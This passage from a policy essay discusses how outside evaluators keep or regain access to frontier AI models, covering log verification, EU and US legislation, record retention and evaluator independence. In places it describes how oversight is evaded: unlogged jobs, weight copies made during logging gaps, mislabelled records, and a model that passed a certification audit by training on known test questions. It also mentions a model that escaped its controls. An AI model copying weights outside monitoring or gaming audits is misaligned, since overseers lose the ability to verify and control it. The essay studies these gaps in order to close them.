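If the evaluator reruns 1,000 entries and finds no mismatch, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.3 percent of all entries are false. Among 200,000 entries, that still allows up to 600 false ones, so the sample is good evidence against widespread falsification but could easily miss a single secret job.

An exact rerun also requires the weights in the format the developer served, the same type of chip, the same division of the model among chips, the same software versions, and the same number of requests processed together. According to Cankaya, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes a single number. If a rerun does not match, the developer may have lied about the job or the settings, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to distinguish a lie from a fault.

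Some questions cannot be answered even if every file matches. The log covers only the developer's main clusters, so it would not show a job run on a rented machine elsewhere or a copy of the weights sent over an unlogged connection. The three missing hours would have been long enough to copy a large model several times. The evaluator can say that the developer's records show no unmonitored use of A, B or C in the 1,437 hours they cover, but it cannot rule out that such use occurred.

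### Theft, privacy, cost and trade secrets

Every stored copy of a powerful model's weights could be stolen. But a developer can keep a retired model offline, where it is harder to reach than on live servers, so preserving it need not add much risk. The decision is harder when a model has already escaped its controls. If theft or another escape looks likely, deleting the model may be the right choice, even though investigators could no longer test it. OpenAI took a middle course with the model behind the Hugging Face attack by deactivating and encrypting its weights.

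Logs that include prompts contain users' private conversations. A log that records only which model ran, when and for whom avoids much of this problem, but an evaluator cannot check such entries by rerunning them. Where the content matters, developers can fingerprint each entry separately, then repeatedly combine the fingerprints in pairs until one is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry is in an hour's log of a million entries, the developer has to supply only that entry and 20 fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The developer can also delete one user's conversation, keep its fingerprint, and leave the rest of the log checkable.

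The same structure protects trade secrets, since the developer can disclose one job without disclosing the others. The pattern of deposits could still leak some information. If the developer deposited a fingerprint for every job, outsiders could count its experiments. Depositing one fingerprint an hour prevents this, because the pattern is the same whether the clusters are busy or idle.

Storing a checkpoint is cheap, but examining it costs more. At a typical cloud price of about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a two-terabyte checkpoint costs roughly $480 a year to store. Cankaya thinks a full monitoring system should cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but nobody has built one to find out. In the experience of Trask and colleagues, the main bottleneck for enclave tests is now lawyers and people who can review code, rather than computing.

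### False records, faithfully preserved

A fingerprint proves that a record has not changed since the deposit, but the record may have been false from the start. If a developer labels a dangerous experiment as routine maintenance and then deposits the log, the fingerprint will still match. Cankaya's network devices are meant to prevent this by capturing the traffic directly instead of relying on the developer's description. Without them, an evaluator can compare the log with records that someone else holds, such as a cloud provider's bills.

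Luck and colleagues show that even an accurate fingerprint of the real model can mislead. They assumed that a developer knew the test questions in advance and chose its training data accordingly. Although the cryptography worked correctly throughout, one of their models passed an audit that required 99 percent accuracy, then got less than 30 percent right on new questions of the same kind. They examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable.

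Their remedy requires the developer to commit to the model before the evaluator tests it on questions the developer has never seen. This conflicts with a returning evaluator's need to repeat its old tests, which may have leaked during the gap. The evaluator should therefore run both the old tests and the new ones and compare the scores, as METR did with its public and private tasks.

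## Access rules that survive a dispute

Saved checkpoints and sealed logs help an evaluator only if the developer keeps making them during a dispute and later lets the evaluator examine them. Both depend on rules, and a full set would have seven elements: a right of access that the developer cannot simply withdraw, notice before access ends, minimum access that continues during a dispute, a duty to keep records, more than one evaluator in more than one country, evaluators who work inside the developer, and an agreed procedure for restoring access. No AI law contains all seven, and most contain parts of one or two.

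### Who has a legal right to test

The strongest right of access now in force is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 92 lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. It can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for serious, wide-reaching harm that the most capable models could cause. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Each demand sets a deadline, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to punish a refusal with a fine of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

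The Commission must give reasons each time it demands access under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, so the power resembles the IAEA's special inspections more than its routine ones. METR or Apollo Research could use it only if the Commission appointed them. Article 92 also has no rule for access that starts on time and then stops.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers more routine testing. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025. Signatories agree to give external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. The code gives 20 business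 days as an example of adequate time. After release, signatories must also give external evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code excuses a signatory from using outside evaluators if the signatory has already assessed a similarly safe model, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Hurel and colleagues add that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient access. In a dispute, a developer could therefore argue that it had already given enough, and the code has no procedure for continuing the tests in the meantime.

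California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that they used none. The law gives evaluators no right of access, so they cannot use it to regain access if a developer shuts them out.

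SB 53 might still help an evaluator indirectly, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework promises outside testing before every major release and the developer then refuses to allow it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But that is a small sum for a frontier developer, and the risk of a penalty gives it a reason to promise less.

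New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new state office will oversee the developers. Like SB 53, the act gives outside evaluators no right to test a model and no protection against losing access.

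Congress had three major bills before it in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testing. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act required large developers to undergo independent audits.

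The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a standing right of access, because its evaluators would not need the company's invitation. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said she wanted Americans' safety never to depend on "a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and until then federal arrangements remain largely voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed in September to terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up those terms as "police yourselves". In December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers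 until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors also need protection against dismissal halfway through an audit.

### Notice, and what continues during a dispute

Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a released model. Neither the EU's rules nor the two state laws give evaluators similar notice before they lose access. Notice would let an evaluator take a last baseline by recording the model's exact version, saving samples of its output and finishing the most important tests. Ten business days would usually be enough for METR to measure a model's time horizon once. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw may have to cut access immediately, but it could still give its reasons in writing and preserve the affected version so that the evaluator can take the baseline later.

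Deadlines can let a developer benefit from a dispute over access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISI to assess each model before release but let the developer release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The paper's concern is that CAISI may not have enough staff, but a developer could also cause a missed deadline by withholding access. If an evaluator has 30 days, the developer cuts off the evaluator's access on day 10, and the dispute lasts until day 30, the developer can release the model after only a third of the planned testing.

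The review period should pause whenever the developer interrupts the work. It should generally keep running if the evaluator causes the delay, since otherwise an understaffed agency could block a release indefinitely by doing nothing. A safety pause like the British institute's in August 2026 is harder to classify. A short, fixed extension would give the evaluator time to deal with the problem without letting it delay the release indefinitely.

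While testing is stopped, it would be reasonable to require the developer, at a minimum, to keep providing hourly fingerprints of its logs, preserve the checkpoints the evaluator had been testing, report serious incidents promptly, and let the evaluator use any model that the public can still use. The developer would give up very little, because none of this lets the evaluator see unreleased work.

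The minimum should also have no expiry date. Iran's 2021 agreement to keep the cameras recording lasted only three months, so each renewal had to be negotiated. An AI access agreement could keep the minimum in force until both sides agree to end it or an arbitrator decides that it should end. None of the rules in the EU, California or New York provides for this. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the federal bills covers who would test models and who could block them, but mentions no such minimum.

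Hurel and colleagues identify a security problem with access that never ends. Their framework, based on workshops with 39 experts and supported by Google, lists seven threats from outside evaluation. One is "Access Persistence", and the remedies include time-bound access. An attacker could use an evaluator's forgotten login to get into the company's systems months after the tests have finished.

An evaluator can have a permanent right to return without a permanent login. Its passwords could expire after every session, as long as the agreement required the developer to issue new ones on request. Hurel and colleagues cover private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators. Their matrix of access types and risks could still help in any negotiation over minimum access, because it separates a request for a model's answers from a far more sensitive request for its weights.

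### What developers have to keep

The EU's rules contain the longest retention periods. Signatories to the code must keep their documentation, including descriptions of their model evaluations and the results, for at least ten years after placing a model on the market. They must keep data about serious incidents for at least five years. The AI Act itself also requires most developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. This keeps one copy out of reach of a fire or a court order in California, but the representative works for the developer and so is not a neutral custodian.

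None of these duties covers the weights. The code's security requirements for a model end once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so the code clearly allows deletion. An investigator in 2035 could read a description of a test from 2026 but have no model to repeat it on.

California requires less. If a developer redacts something from a document it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries contain the company's conclusions, but an outsider would need the underlying logs to check them.

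The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a much more useful rule. It would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. Later amendments replaced most of the bill's text with California's approach and apparently removed this requirement.

| Rule | Outside testing | Record-keeping | Interrupted access |
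|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand access and fine a refusal | Technical documentation, with a representative's copy kept for ten years | A deadline for giving access, but no rule on keeping it |
| EU code of practice | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Documentation for ten years, incident data for five | No notice period or continuing minimum |
| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose how they use third parties | Unredacted versions of published documents for five years | Nothing |
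| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Nothing |

Records need to be kept for longer than the gap and the investigation that follows it combined. If a cloud service keeps account activity records for 90 days and an evaluator returns after 60, the evaluator has 30 days before the first entries from the gap are deleted. After a gap of 100 days, the entries from the first ten days are already gone. Longer retention helps, but nobody knows in advance how long a dispute will last.

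American courts require parties to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Companies then suspend automatic deletion, which lawyers call a litigation hold. An access agreement could impose the same duty as soon as either side gives notice of a dispute. As the North Korean freeze showed, the duty should not depend on progress in the wider negotiation, and the agreement should name the records it covers: checkpoints, job logs, transcripts and the settings needed to run a model again.

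### A second evaluator in a second country

Two evaluators are safer than one only if they are unlikely to lose access for the same reason. Suppose that in any given quarter there is a 5 percent chance that the government will suspend all outside testing, and a separate 5 percent chance that a developer will fall out with any particular evaluator. A developer with one evaluator would then have a 9.8 percent chance of losing it. With two, the chance of losing both is

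0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 5.2 percent

Having a second evaluator removes nearly all the risk that a private dispute will interrupt access. It doesn't reduce the risk from a government order unless the two evaluators are in different countries and the order covers only one of them, in which case the other can continue.

Most rules and proposals set a lower standard than this. The EU code requires an "adequate" number of evaluators after release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. That goes beyond what California and New York require, but a developer with only one evaluator can still end all outside testing with a single decision.

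The three federal bills share a weakness because each would put the new regulator in the Department of Commerce, which ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access in June. The verification organisations under MONITOR and FRONTIER might lose their access through an order from the department that oversees them, even if they are independent of the AI companies. State regulators would provide some protection, since none of the bills overrides stronger state laws. An evaluator in Britain or the EU would provide more, as long as the US government let the developer give it access.

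### Working inside the company

An evaluator who works on site at the developer can notice a change of plan or an unexplained shutdown of jobs that a remote tester would miss. Anthropic has had on-site evaluators since October 2026. In November, its chief executive proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): on-site evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control of the overall pace. Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalise, so for now the evaluators stay at Anthropic's invitation.

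Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to criticise them. They may want a job at the company or gradually adopt its view of which risks are normal. The field is small enough for this to be a practical concern. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. A member of the paper's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise and need not involve misconduct, but they make it harder to find an evaluator with no past or future tie to a developer.

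*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Rotating resident evaluators would also help. The American nuclear regulator has long placed resident inspectors at power plants, usually for no more than seven years at one plant. AI changes faster than reactors, so a year or two might be a better limit, with overlapping terms so that departing residents can pass on knowledge that is not in the files. An outside team could periodically repeat some of the residents' work.

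Payment raises the same problem. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. This rule protects the fee for the current report, but an evaluator who expects to need the next contract may still soften its findings.

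*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged Anthropic’s draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). If all developers paid a levy into a fund distributed by a public body, an evaluator’s income would not depend on any one company’s goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on payment models that reduce this dependence.

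Government residents, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would avoid the fee but could still be tempted by a better-paid job. They would also answer to an administration that may favour the company for political reasons. Because a company and a government rarely want to hide the same thing, using both public and private residents seems better than using only one kind.

### The order of work on return

When access resumes, the developer will probably want the evaluator to start with its newest model, especially if a release is close, but the evaluator will also have work to finish from before the interruption. A sensible procedure would first have the evaluator collect the deposited fingerprints and the developer confirm that it has stopped all automatic deletion. This could take a single day, and it prevents more evidence from disappearing while the two sides discuss the rest.

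Next, the evaluator establishes a baseline by listing every model now in use, including internal ones, taking their fingerprints, and running a fixed set of old and new tests on the most capable. If it spent the first four weeks reconstructing the past instead, a 60-day gap in its knowledge of current models would become an 88-day gap. The baseline also gives the reconstruction a starting point, because an evaluator who finds an unfamiliar model in use can search the logs for the day it first appears.

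The evaluator can then investigate the gap in access by checking the logs and interviewing staff. Afterwards, it publishes what it verified, what it inferred and which hours or models it could not examine. It resumes its ordinary programme of new tests only after publishing these findings.

The best argument against this order is that a dangerous new model matters more than an old gap. That is often true when a release is days away, and a second team should then test the new model while the first investigates the gap. An evaluator with only one team could reasonably test the new model straight after the baseline, because the developer is now preserving the evidence from the gap. The agreement should bar the developer from making access to the new model conditional on dropping questions about the gap.

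The auditing framework proposes that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when they fail, and that major events such as a release or a serious incident trigger a new review. None of its eight principles specifically addresses interrupted access, but an evaluator could easily cover it by stating in its reports that a finding is valid only while agreed access continues. Losing access would then suspend the finding, and regaining it would trigger a new review.

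### A government's order and a company's refusal

The June 2026 order and a developer's own refusal put these rules under different kinds of strain.

| Element | When a government orders the cut-off | When the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Little help, unless the law exempts evaluators from such orders | Strong help, if a regulator can impose large fines |
| Notice | Little help, since an order can take effect at once | Time for a last baseline |
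| Continuing minimum | Strong help, if it gives nobody use of the model | Strong help, if a custodian outside the company receives the fingerprints |
| Duty to keep records | Strong help | Strong help against routine deletion, less against deliberate destruction |
| Second evaluator abroad | Helps only if the order leaves it alone | Helps if the quarrel is with one evaluator |
| Residents | Helps if the order does not cover them | Little help, since the developer controls the building |
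| Procedure for return | Saves time afterwards | Prevents the developer from setting new conditions |

A contract cannot oblige a developer to break the law, so the Commerce Department's order would have overridden even a perfect access agreement in June. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, but it could have done so for a few resident evaluators whose passports it had already checked, so an American among them could probably have kept working. The order also did not require deleting anything, and a duty to preserve the version from before the cut-off would have let evaluators compare Fable 5's old and new safeguards in July.

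Congress could go further by requiring any such order to state whether it applies to evaluators, and by exempting them unless the government gives a specific reason not to. Even when there is a good reason, the order could leave the continuing minimum in place, because a British institute that holds only fingerprints learns nothing it could use to attack American systems.

European law might conflict with an American order like the one in June. If the Commission demanded access for its experts under Article 92 while the US government forbade it, the developer would have to disobey one of them or withdraw the model from Europe. Nobody has yet tested whether the AI Act covers a version available only to American organisations. It may not, because the Act applies to models on the EU market. But a developer that sells the same underlying model to Europeans with stronger safeguards would have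 trouble making that argument, because the code gives evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

A refusal by the developer is easier to deal with in law. The Commission can fine the developer, and under the MONITOR Act the government could withhold approval for its model. Where no authority has such powers, the developer's need for a current audit could have a similar effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making audits a condition of government contracts. If the audit lapsed as soon as the developer shut out its auditor, the developer could lose sales within weeks. This works only if buyers insist on the condition, and a government that badly wants a model may waive it.

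Washington had a security reason for wanting to test new models first, but Britain and the EU also have a serious reason to test them, because their citizens use the same models. Giving the American evaluator priority for a fixed period would accommodate both. For example, it could have the first ten business days, and the developer would preserve that version of the model so that allied evaluators could test it afterward. Allies would still depend on Washington to keep the agreement. A country that cannot accept this would need bargaining power, such as control over access to a large market.

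Cost limits some elements more than others, mainly because experienced evaluators are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, a government evaluator could be faster than a new private industry of assessors. Placing four residents at each lab would take 20 people, about a fifth of the staff of Britain's institute. A government could afford that, but it would be a heavy burden for a nonprofit that also has to do its ordinary testing.

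Developers could adopt the easiest elements now, without waiting for Congress, by writing a notice period, a ban on deletion during disputes and the order of work once access resumes into their next evaluation contracts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and a contract between a company and an evaluator it chose leaves the company with a good deal of control. But a signed contract is harder to abandon quietly than an invitation, and a later law could make its terms compulsory.
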